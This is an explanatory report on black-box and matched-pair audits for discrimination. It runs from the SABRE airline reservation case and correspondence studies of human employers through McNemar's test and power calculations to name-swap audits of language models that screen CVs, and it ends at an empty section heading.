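# Black-Box Audits of Algorithms for Discrimination, and What They Can Show About Intent

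## Black-box audits and the question of intent

A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor does not see the code, the weights (the learned numbers inside a model), the training data or the company's internal documents. Researchers, journalists and regulators use such audits to find out whether software that ranks job applicants, prices loans or chooses who sees an advertisement gives some groups worse results than others. Auditors can often find a pattern in the outputs fairly easily, but it is much harder to work out why the pattern is there and whether anyone intended it. An early case from the airline business is useful because someone publicly said whether the pattern was intended, which is unusual.

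### SABRE and the four claims

American Airlines built SABRE, a computerised reservation system, with IBM and opened it to travel agents in 1976. SABRE listed rivals' flights as well as American's own, because agents would have had little use for a system that covered only one airline. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), employees at American learned that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, even when it was not the best match for the customer. A 1982 study by American found that more than half of bookings went to the first flight listed. Inside the company, employees called work on the order of the list "screen science".

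In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), an appeals court ruling on the regulations that followed, the Seventh Circuit gave an example of how an owner could tilt the list. United, which owned a competing system, and Frontier both fly nonstop from Denver to New York. Frontier leaves at noon and United at 12:25, and the customer wants to leave around noon. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it ranks Frontier's flight as though it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen still shows the real times, so a moderately alert agent will not mistake one flight for the other. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a penalty could push a convenient one onto a second screen that the agent never opened.

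Agents and rival airlines could not see inside SABRE, but they could see that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Complaints reached Congress, and at its request the Civil Aeronautics Board (then the airlines' economic regulator) and the Justice Department began to investigate in 1982. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the preference was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the [SABRE] system". In 1984 the Board banned biased displays and required system operators to tell anyone who asked what criteria they used to order flights and how they weighted them. The ban lasted twenty years. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) set its end for July 2004, by which time no US airline owned a system.

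SABRE favoured an airline, and race or sex did not come into it. Still, the case helps to separate four claims that accusations of discrimination tend to run together:

1. A disparity exists, meaning a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause.
2. The attribute in question caused the disparity.
3. A particular party's system produced it.
4. Someone meant it.

An agent could have established the first claim just by counting how often American's flights were listed first. That proves little by itself, since American might have had more convenient flights on those routes. Testing the second claim requires comparing flights that are alike in everything except the airline, like the pair from Denver. The complaint about long, expensive flights being listed first was some evidence for the second claim, but it was not a controlled test.

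Even a controlled test could have missed SABRE's bias. A 1990 law review note quoted by Sandvig and colleagues explains that SABRE could favour American by using criteria that matched distinctive features of its flights, such as their connecting points. An auditor who changed only the airline's name would then have found no effect, even though American had picked the criteria to help itself.

Responsibility for the screen seems simple to assign because American ran it, but bookings also depended on agents' habits and the schedules that airlines supplied. In 1986 Delta complained that American was giving SABRE flight times shorter than the real ones, which would lift its flights even under a neutral ranking rule. On a platform open to the public, outsiders can also supply misleading information. Sandvig and colleagues describe YouTube uploaders who, in 2012, labelled videos with suggestive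 thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical clips, presumably so that the recommender would show them next. The system might then link political news to pictures of cleavage even though its designers intended no harm.

Only Crandall's testimony settled the question of intent, and there was no such testimony about the period after the ban. In *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, Rezendes (1988) told Congress on behalf of its audit office, the GAO, that airlines with their own systems were still earning an estimated 9 to 15 percent more revenue than they would have without them, compared with 9 to 24 percent before the ban. The Department of Transportation attributed the remaining advantage to a "halo effect", the goodwill between agents and the airline that supplied their terminals.

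Four years later, by the time of the GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992), bias in the order of the list had virtually gone, but agents could need fewer keystrokes to reach information on the owner's flights, and they got seat assignments on those flights at once. Some of these differences came from deliberate programming choices. Others arose because the owner's internal reservation system shared hardware and software with the one that agents used, and the owner need not have set this up to hurt competitors. No study had shown conclusively what caused the extra revenue. Audits of algorithms usually produce similar evidence, a measured gap with more than one possible explanation and no statement of intent like Crandall's.

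### Terms and measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids people to base certain decisions. A proxy is a feature that is not the protected attribute but carries information about it, as a postcode does where neighbourhoods differ by race. (Connecting points played that part for the airline's name in SABRE.)

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which lawyers usually call intentional discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, prohibits both. The National Law Review noted in spring 2026 that the statute applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other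 selection procedure.

For a rejected applicant, deliberate exclusion is a different wrong from exclusion caused by a correlation that nobody had examined. A firm that finds an accidental gap needs to repair its model. If the gap was deliberate, the firm has to find out who chose it, and will probably suffer more if it becomes public. The law requires different proof in the two cases, and courts have their own tests for inferring intent from a pattern.

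Two numbers describe most disparities in selection. Both are calculated from the selection rate, which is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied. If a screening tool passes 100 of 200 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women.

- The difference in selection rates is 50 − 35 = 15 percentage points.
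- The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

The ratio of pass rates and the difference between them can give quite different impressions. If the tool had been far more selective, and had passed 5 percent of men and 3.5 percent of women, the ratio would still be 0.70 but the difference would shrink to 1.5 percentage points. With pass rates of 98 percent for men and 95 percent for women, the ratio of 0.97 looks close to equal, yet the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as men. Publishing only one of these numbers leaves out information, so the underlying rates are always worth reporting.

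Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, an impact ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.70, but it would have met the threshold if it had passed 40 women instead of 35. This is one reason to check whether a ratio from a small sample could be due to chance, using the same statistics as matched-pair studies. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. It would be 0.70 whether the women had less of the experience that the job required or the tool marked them down for being women.

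The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported in July that the federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warned employers that they would still face liability for disparate impact after the Guidelines were gone. The impact ratio is simple arithmetic, so it can also be calculated without the Guidelines.

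### From housing tests to algorithm audits

This use of the word "audit" dates from the 1970s, when economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers take part in a real transaction under false pretences and see what happens. In the in-person version, they hire testers to pose as, say, applicants for a job or a mortgage. But two testers always differ in more than their race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it.

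Correspondence tests avoid much of this trouble by using written applications. The researchers write equivalent CVs, put "Emily" on one and "Lakisha" on another, and randomly choose which employer gets which. The two CVs form a matched pair, meaning inputs that are alike except for a signal of the protected attribute. Because the names are assigned at random, a systematic difference in the replies is evidence that the name caused it. Researchers often report the results as simple percentages, partly because audit studies end up in court.

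Audit studies also break some ordinary rules of research ethics. The landlords and employers do not know they are being studied, so they cannot consent, and the honest ones waste time on applicants who do not exist. Scholars have mostly accepted this because they thought the evidence important enough. The early studies also had political aims. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace them to a tradition in which researchers often worked with communities, and recount the argument that later studies drifted from those aims. They also note that people use "audit" rather loosely when the subject is an algorithm.

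In a paper presented in Seattle in May 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method to audit internet platforms. They saw one large difference from the housing tests, which estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords and did not aim at a conclusion about any particular one. An algorithm audit usually has a single named target. Google's share of searches ran as high as 98 percent in some countries, so a study of "all search engines" there would really have been a study of Google. For that reason they compared algorithm audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, and expected organised opposition from the companies. Having a single target also gives the third and fourth claims more weight. A survey can show that discrimination is common among landlords without establishing what any one of them intended, but a finding against one company almost immediately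 raises the question of what that company was trying to do.

Later definitions vary in breadth. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output in order to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) defines an audit as any empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. The review found 62 such studies, 21 of them about discrimination.

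### Five designs

The 2014 paper describes five ways to audit a platform. They differ in who supplies the inputs and in whether the researcher assigns anything at random. Random assignment largely determines how well a design can support the claim that an attribute caused a disparity.

| Design | Who supplies the inputs | Is anything randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Nobody, if the researcher only reads the code | No |
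| Non-invasive user audit | Ordinary users, in their normal use of the platform | No |
| Scraping audit | A researcher's script that sends repeated queries | Not as the 2014 paper describes it |
| Sock puppet audit | Programs that pose as users | Yes, the traits of the simulated users |
| Crowdsourced audit | Paid or volunteer human testers | It can be, if the researcher assigns tasks or identities by chance |

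Sandvig and colleagues doubted that a code audit, which examines the program itself and so is not a black-box audit, would be better than the other four kinds. They pointed out that no company's program is going to contain an instruction to discriminate whenever the user is not white. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. To find out, they fed data into the code and watched the results, which is what an outside auditor does anyway. Some harmful behaviour may also appear only when an algorithm runs on particular data. So access to the code would not necessarily show what caused a discriminatory result, let alone whether anyone intended it.

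In a non-invasive user audit, people answer questions about what a platform showed them, or agree to share their searches and results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but if poorer users get worse search results, many things could explain the difference, including what they searched for. People may also misremember what they saw. In some surveys on other subjects, error rates have reached 50 percent when researchers compared what people reported with what they had done. Browser plug-ins that record the page reduce memory errors, but they don't show what caused a difference in results.

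Scraping suits information that is already public. For instance, a journalist at *The Atlantic* queried Netflix web addresses one after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film. Sandvig and colleagues wrote that scraping involves no randomisation or manipulation, but this seems too strict as a general rule. A researcher can use a scraping script to run an experiment by sending the same query many times and changing one word at random.

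The sock puppet audit is the type most similar to the housing test, but it uses simulated accounts or browsers instead of hired testers. The researcher can give a sock puppet a trait that real volunteers might not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV infection. The method involves deception and adds false data to the system being studied. Nobody knew how many fake users it would take to expose a misbehaving algorithm, or whether that many would change the behaviour under study.

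Crowdsourced audits use people instead of programs. Sandvig and colleagues thought them the most promising of the five designs, largely for legal reasons. They feared that automated access would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised use of computers, but expected that paying a person to do the same thing would be safe. An informal version already existed on the website BiddingForTravel, where members shared their bids for hotel rooms on Priceline. Comparing these bids led them to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false.

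Bandy kept most of this scheme, but left out the user survey and added the "carrier puppet", a simulated user whose actions affect the real system and may affect other people, as when a fake passenger summons a real driver. The 2014 list also does not cover two other ways of studying discrimination: buying advertisements to see whom a platform shows them to, and analysing records of decisions about real people.

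## Matched-pair experiments and how their results are tested

Auditors of software have borrowed both the design and the statistics of the matched-pair CV experiments that economists run on human employers.

### The design and McNemar's test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a base profile, such as a CV with a plausible work history for the job.
2. Make two versions that carry different signals of the protected attribute, usually different names.
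3. Randomise the order in which the versions go out. If the two CVs also have to differ in wording or layout, so that the employer does not notice the test, randomise which of them gets which name.
4. Record what happens to both versions.
5. Subtract one outcome from the other within each pair, and average the differences over all the pairs.

Let the outcome be 1 if an application gets a callback and 0 if it does not. The difference within a pair (A minus B) is then 1 if only A gets a callback, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. If only A gets a callback in b of the n pairs, and only B does in c of them, the mean difference is (b − c) / n.

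Suppose an auditor sends out 1,000 pairs, with these results:

| | B gets a callback | B gets none |
|---|---|---|
| A gets a callback | 138 pairs | 62 pairs |
| A gets none | 38 pairs | 762 pairs |

The estimated gap is (62 − 38) / 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points, which is also the difference between the overall callback rates of 20.0 and 17.6 percent. The impact ratio is 0.88, so the result would pass the four-fifths rule.

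To find out whether chance could explain the gap, researchers usually use McNemar's test. It starts from the assumption that the name makes no difference. In that case a pair that splits, with only one version getting a callback, is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A hundred tosses of a fair coin give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 62 is 2.4 standard deviations too many. The test statistic is the square of that number:

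(b − c)² / (b + c) = 24² / 100 = 5.76

A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 62 to 38 about 1.6 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.016). The 900 pairs that did not split do not enter the test, but they still affect the size of the gap. If the same 62 and 38 had come from 10,000 pairs, the p-value would be identical and the gap would be only 0.24 points. Reporting the gap with a confidence interval is therefore better. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.4 points.

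The formula is an approximation, and the traditional advice for small samples is to add up the exact coin-toss probabilities instead. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the alternatives in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. They found the exact test far too strict. Its false alarm rate was supposed to be 5 percent but never reached 4 percent, and it needed considerably more pairs to detect a real difference. They recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the example, the exact test gives 0.021 and the mid-p version gives 0.016, so the choice hardly matters, but it could in an audit with 15 split pairs.

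### What changes when the subject is software

An employer who receives the same CV twice will probably notice, so researchers who test people have to write two similar CVs and rely on random assignment to even out the differences between them. An auditor testing software can normally submit the same text twice with only the name changed.

If the system is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, chance plays no part in the result for a given pair. If the 1,000 pairs had gone to such a system, the name would have decided the outcome in all 100 split pairs, including the 38 that went in B's favour. McNemar's test would then assess whether the changes favour A more often than B in the wider population of profiles from which the auditor drew the 1,000. If the auditor made up the profiles instead of sampling them, it isn't clear what that population is.

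A single split pair also doesn't show that the system responded to race or sex, because any change of name might have changed the output. Auditors can check this by using several names for each group and by running some pairs in which both names signal the same group. If the same-group pairs split as often as the others, the system is sensitive to names in general, and the evidence about the protected attribute has to come from whether splits between the groups favor one of them.

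Other systems, including many language models, produce partly random output, so one query of each version reveals little. Suppose a system passes a particular CV 60 percent of the time under name A and 50 percent under name B. A single pair of queries will favour A 30 percent of the time, favour B 20 percent of the time, and show no difference the other 50 percent. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about 390 queries of each version. Those queries make the estimate for this one CV more precise but provide no information about other CVs. Counting them as 390 independent pairs would badly overstate the evidence about the system as a whole.

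The results of a matched-pair experiment apply only to profiles like the ones the auditor chose. If every CV is strong enough to pass easily, a system that marks women down by a few points will still pass both CVs in every pair. If the system reveals scores, the auditor can average the score differences within pairs and use a paired t-test, which can detect a penalty too small to change any decision in the sample.

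### Why finding no effect is weak evidence

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the true gap is 2.4 points and a tenth of pairs split, as in the example. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an audit of 200 pairs would detect the gap only about 19 percent of the time. A typical result would be 12 splits one way and 8 the other, with a p-value of 0.37. The confidence interval would run from −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the auditor could not rule out a gap more than twice as large as the true one. Even with 1,000 pairs, the power is only about 67 percent.

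The usual target is 80 percent. Connor's formula from 1987, as given in the online *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, shows how many pairs this takes. With g for the gap and d for the share of pairs that split, it is:

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

| Gap to detect | Share of pairs that split | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
| 2.4 points | 10% | about 1,360 |
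| 2.4 points | 30% | about 4,090 |
| 1 point | 10% | about 7,850 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. The number also rises when more pairs get different outcomes for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) point out in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that this share is hard to know in advance. An auditor testing software can usually run thousands of pairs, so there is less excuse for an underpowered test.

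Testing more pairs does not help an auditor detect discrimination if the effects cancel out. A system that favours men for warehouse jobs and women for shop jobs could have an average gap of zero, so the auditor would have to analyse the two kinds of job separately.

### Experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002, for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They picked racially distinctive first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect a person with each name to be. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents did not recognise as such.

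Most employers received four CVs, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one CV had a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Of the 4,870 CVs, those with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 percent. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about what an applicant would gain from eight more years of experience.

Counting callbacks by advertisement shows the paired structure. White-sounding names got more callbacks from 111 employers, Black-sounding names got more from 46, and the other 1,166 employers treated the two groups equally. McNemar's formula gives 65² / 157, or about 26.9, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. But 1,103 of the 1,166 employers who treated the groups equally called nobody. This is poor evidence of fairness, since an employer who calls almost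 nobody has little opportunity to discriminate visibly.

A better CV raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that recruiters with a large pile of CVs may stop reading when they see a Black name, before reaching the qualifications. Email experiments have a similar difficulty, because the recipient sees the name in the address before deciding whether to open the message. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* derives the resulting bias and proposes showing all the signals, including the racial one, either before the recipient opens the email or only inside it.

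The study examined a labour market, and with at most four CVs per advertisement it could show little about any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed their experiment to test particular companies. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, aiming for 125 vacancies per firm, each in a different county. Most vacancies received eight applications in four pairs, a day or two apart, with one white and one Black name in each pair. They sent about 84,000 applications in five waves from late 2019 into 2021, pausing for several months because of the pandemic.

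In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points. The difference between the two studies is much larger when each gap is measured relative to the overall response rate, which was nearly three times as high in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

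The racial gap varied widely between firms. Its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gap between men and women varied even more, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the average alone would have shown no effect of sex.

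Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold at which no more than 5 percent of flagged firms should be false positives, so about 22 of the 23 should be real cases. At the same threshold, they identified one firm as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women.

An application to one of these firms may pass through a vendor's website, screening software and a local manager. The experiment measures only the final outcome, so it can attribute a gap to a firm more easily than to any part of the firm's hiring process. Gaps differed little between the vendors that ran the hiring websites, so the researchers thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between firms. This evidence is indirect, and it leaves open whether software contributed to a gap that many firms shared. Firms whose callbacks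 came from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, which may reflect their human resources practices.

### From an average gap to one employer

Suppose an employer receives applications from two white and two Black applicants and calls back only the white ones. In a study of a thousand employers, some will do this by chance, without discriminating. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) show how to use the results from all the other employers to estimate the probability that such an employer discriminates.

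They assume that each job has one probability of calling back a white applicant and another of calling back a Black applicant, and say that the job discriminates if the two differ. By Bayes' rule:

P(discriminates | callbacks) = P(callbacks | discriminates) × P(discriminates) / P(callbacks)

The difficult term is P(discriminates), the share of all jobs that discriminate. With only four applications per job, many different distributions of employer behaviour fit the data equally well, so Kline and Walters calculate the lowest probability consistent with the results.

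In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 19 employers called back both white applicants and neither Black one, and six did the reverse. Employers who ignore names should produce these two patterns equally often, so even if they produced all six reverse cases, they would account for only about six of the 19. By this rough argument, the other 13, or 68 percent, would be discriminating. The full method in the 2020 working-paper version uses every callback pattern at once and raises the minimum to 72 percent. Across all jobs in the study, the same method puts the minimum share that discriminated at 13 percent.

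The corresponding minimum is 85 percent for a later experiment by Nunley and colleagues with 2,305 job listings. These minimums are less certain than they appear. Kline and Walters also fit to the Nunley data a simpler model that divides jobs into those where the employer discriminates and those where it does not. They estimate that 17 percent of jobs are in the first group and that an employer with the suspicious pattern has a 62 percent probability of discriminating, which is below the supposed minimum. Both calculations support investigating the employer, but 62 percent would be a weak basis for a public accusation.

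Under the simpler model, a significance test is also a poor way to decide whom to accuse. If a regulator sent two pairs to each job and investigated every employer whose result was significant at the 1 percent level, most of the employers investigated would not be discriminating. Employers who don't discriminate are so much more numerous that even a low rate of false alarms among them produces more cases than the real discriminators do. Requiring an 80 percent probability that the employer discriminates solves that problem, but with two pairs almost no employer would reach it. With five pairs per job, the regulator would catch about 7.5 percent of the discriminating jobs and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 percent of the others.

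The method assumes that callbacks are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, employers stopped calling once they had found enough good candidates. Kline and Walters looked for signs of this in the order of callbacks in a Mexican experiment with eight applications per job, and found none. They suspect the assumption would fail if someone sent many more applications to one vacancy.

An auditor testing a single software system is in a better position, because they can send it thousands of matched pairs. The results soon outweigh any assumption about how common discrimination is elsewhere. In either setting, the test gives a probability that the decision-maker treats the groups differently. Estimating the probability that someone intended the difference requires separate evidence.

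### Unseen differences between groups

Employers may expect different things of two applicants whose CVs match. Heckman and Siegelman showed in 1993 that this can create or hide a gap even when the two groups are equally good on average, if one group varies more than the other in qualities the CV does not show.

Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose overall quality is above some bar. Overall quality is the sum of what the CV shows and an unseen part, which is normally distributed with an average of zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B. If the CV is one unit below the bar, an applicant from A gets a callback 16 percent of the time and an applicant from B 21 percent of the time. If the CV is one unit above the bar, the figures are 84 and 79 percent. So an employer who uses the same bar for everyone seems to favour B when the researcher sends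 weak CVs and A when the researcher sends strong ones.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, shows how to correct for this if the CVs vary in quality. The correction assumes that a given improvement in a CV is worth the same in both groups. Callbacks then rise less for the more variable group, and comparing the two responses shows how much the groups differ in spread. In the example, the better CV moves group A's callback rate by 2 standard deviations on the normal curve (from 16 to 84 percent) and group B's by only 1.6. The ratio of 0.8 equals the ratio of the two spreads, and no gap remains after the researcher adjusts for it.

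The assumption may be wrong, however. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better CVs did little to raise callbacks for applicants with Black-sounding names. Employers may have seen those applicants as more variable. If so, the raw gap probably understates discrimination, because the more variable group should have had an advantage when callback rates were this low. It may also be that recruiters stopped reading when they saw the name, in which case the correction would be misleading.

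The variance problem seems more damaging for tests with live actors than for tests on paper. An interviewer sees things about the actors that the researchers cannot control. A recruiter reading a written application can only infer unseen differences between Emily and Lakisha from their names. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Kline and colleagues note that it typically involves disparate treatment, as prejudice does. With software, the auditor often controls the whole input, so a finding that the name changed the output remains valid. But the size and even the direction of the gap may depend on the strength of the profiles, so auditors have good reason to test weak, average and strong ones.

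### Names that also signal class

An employer may infer an applicant's social class as well as race from a name. In the Massachusetts birth records, 61 percent of babies with the Black female names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92 percent for the white female names. An employer who cared only about class might have produced the same results.

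Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether class was driving the gap by comparing names within each combination of race and sex. If it was, names with better-educated mothers should have got more callbacks. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. Among the Black female names, Latonya, with the least-educated mothers, got callbacks 9.1 percent of the time, and Aisha, with the best-educated, got 2.2 percent. A good address raised callbacks but did not help Black applicants more than white ones, whereas one might expect it to help them more if employers had been worried about a poor background.

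That test has very little power because each group has only nine names. The much larger experiment by Kline and colleagues is better evidence, and it also found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex. Neither comparison can rule out that employers associate all distinctively Black names with a lower class. To separate the effects of race and class, a researcher would have to vary the signals of each independently.

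This may matter less for the law than for social science. Kline and Walters expect that courts would treat an employer's use of distinctively Black names as a pretext for discrimination, even if the employer was trying to guess at parental background. An auditor can accurately report that these names reduced callbacks, then argue separately for the inference from names to race.

### Whether race can vary on its own

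Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes the more basic objection that matched-pair studies wrongly treat race as something a researcher could change while keeping the rest of the person the same. She argues that racial categories consist of social meanings and practices, so a person could not stay otherwise identical if these changed. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the term both describes an action and evaluates it. On her account, identifying discrimination requires an account of what the categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment, as well as evidence of a causal effect.

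The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) applies the same criticism to machine learning, where some definitions of fairness depend on what a model would have done if a person's race had been different.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two ways to keep the causal approach. One is to say that the experiment changes the employer's perception of race, not race itself. The other is to treat race as a bundle of components, some of which a researcher can change separately. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that we cannot explain racial discrimination unless we accept race as a cause. The appeal to perception is the most natural defence of a CV experiment, since a researcher can change the name on a CV. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether the effect of perceived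 race is the same as disparate treatment, which is how researchers commonly interpret it. The dispute is still open, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) examines the question using the formal causal models behind many definitions of algorithmic fairness.

None of this undermines the narrow result that changing the name changed the callback rate. The objection matters more when a test finds no difference, as with SABRE, where changing only the airline's name could have missed the bias. A screening tool that rejects everyone from certain postcodes will treat Emily and Lakisha alike if their CVs carry the same address, even if real applicants called Lakisha are much more likely to live in those postcodes. The auditor has deliberately removed that difference, and whether that was right depends on whether postcode is a fair basis for the decision.

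## Matched-pair tests of language models used in hiring

Many employers now use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read and score CVs. An auditor can test whether the name on a CV affects such a model's response by querying the model, without involving an employer.

### Running the experiment

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair differed only in their names, which were taken from the lists used in the experiments on human employers.

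Each query showed the model one candidate. A standing instruction told the model to act as an HR manager and decide whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. The query then gave the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by the candidate's profile, and asked for one word, yes or no. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero. Every model received the same prompt and the same 24,024 pairs. These are six of the fourteen results:

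| Model | Released | Callback rate | White minus Black (points) | Only white name called | Only Black name called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
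| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by about as much as the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did. The other thirteen models all leaned towards Black names, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the twelve other models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, including Claude 3 Haiku, by 5.8 points.

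Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers caused it by trying to adjust their models' behaviour after initial training. Their explanation is plausible, but their sample has only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak.

The two right-hand columns show how often pairs split, which the average gap conceals. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, yet in 2,803 pairs only one candidate got a callback. Those split pairs account for roughly 45 percent of its callbacks. The model may be very sensitive to individual names. Its answers may also be partly random, since a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same output every time. Gao and colleagues treated the answers as deterministic, so their counts cannot separate these explanations. An auditor could separate them by submitting each CV twice under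 the same name and counting how often the two answers differ.

### What cheap queries make possible

Gao and colleagues collected more than 670,000 decisions in their test for race alone, about eight times the number of applications in Kline and colleagues' experiment. With that many queries, an auditor can examine combinations of attributes, many occupations and several versions of the prompt.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked five models to score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. Strictly speaking, these were not matched pairs. Each CV had a randomly drawn work history, education and set of skills, and one randomly assigned name, and the researchers compared the groups' average scores. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier published a preprint on GPT-3.5 alone, with these results:

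| Compared with white men | Difference in score | Change in the chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Across both sexes, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points lower than white candidates, which was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. But that figure averages a 0.16-point advantage for Black women over white women and a 0.30-point penalty for Black men relative to white men. An audit that compared only Black names with white names would have missed both differences.

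An average loss of 0.3 points out of 100 could still affect which CVs pass a cut-off. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so that average could mean that 6 percent of CVs dropped five points. A CV that fell from 80 to 75 would miss a cut-off of 80, which about 35 percent of the CVs reached.

All five models in the 2025 paper scored women higher than men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article by the same researchers, reports that most of the models scored Black men lower than white men, but later describes both patterns as consistent across all five. The resulting differences in the chance of being hired were about 1 to 3 percentage points.

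Because queries cost little, An and colleagues could also vary the occupation and the prompt. They tested 20 entry-level occupations, and GPT-3.5's gaps persisted both in jobs that employ many women and in jobs that employ few. The basic prompt gave only the job title. Adding a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement, made little difference.

When an audit tests so many combinations, some will look significant by chance. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons on a system with no bias should expect about two to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. When Gao and colleagues applied it, two of their nine significant gaps in favour of Black names, those for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were no longer significant.

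### Realistic hiring prompts

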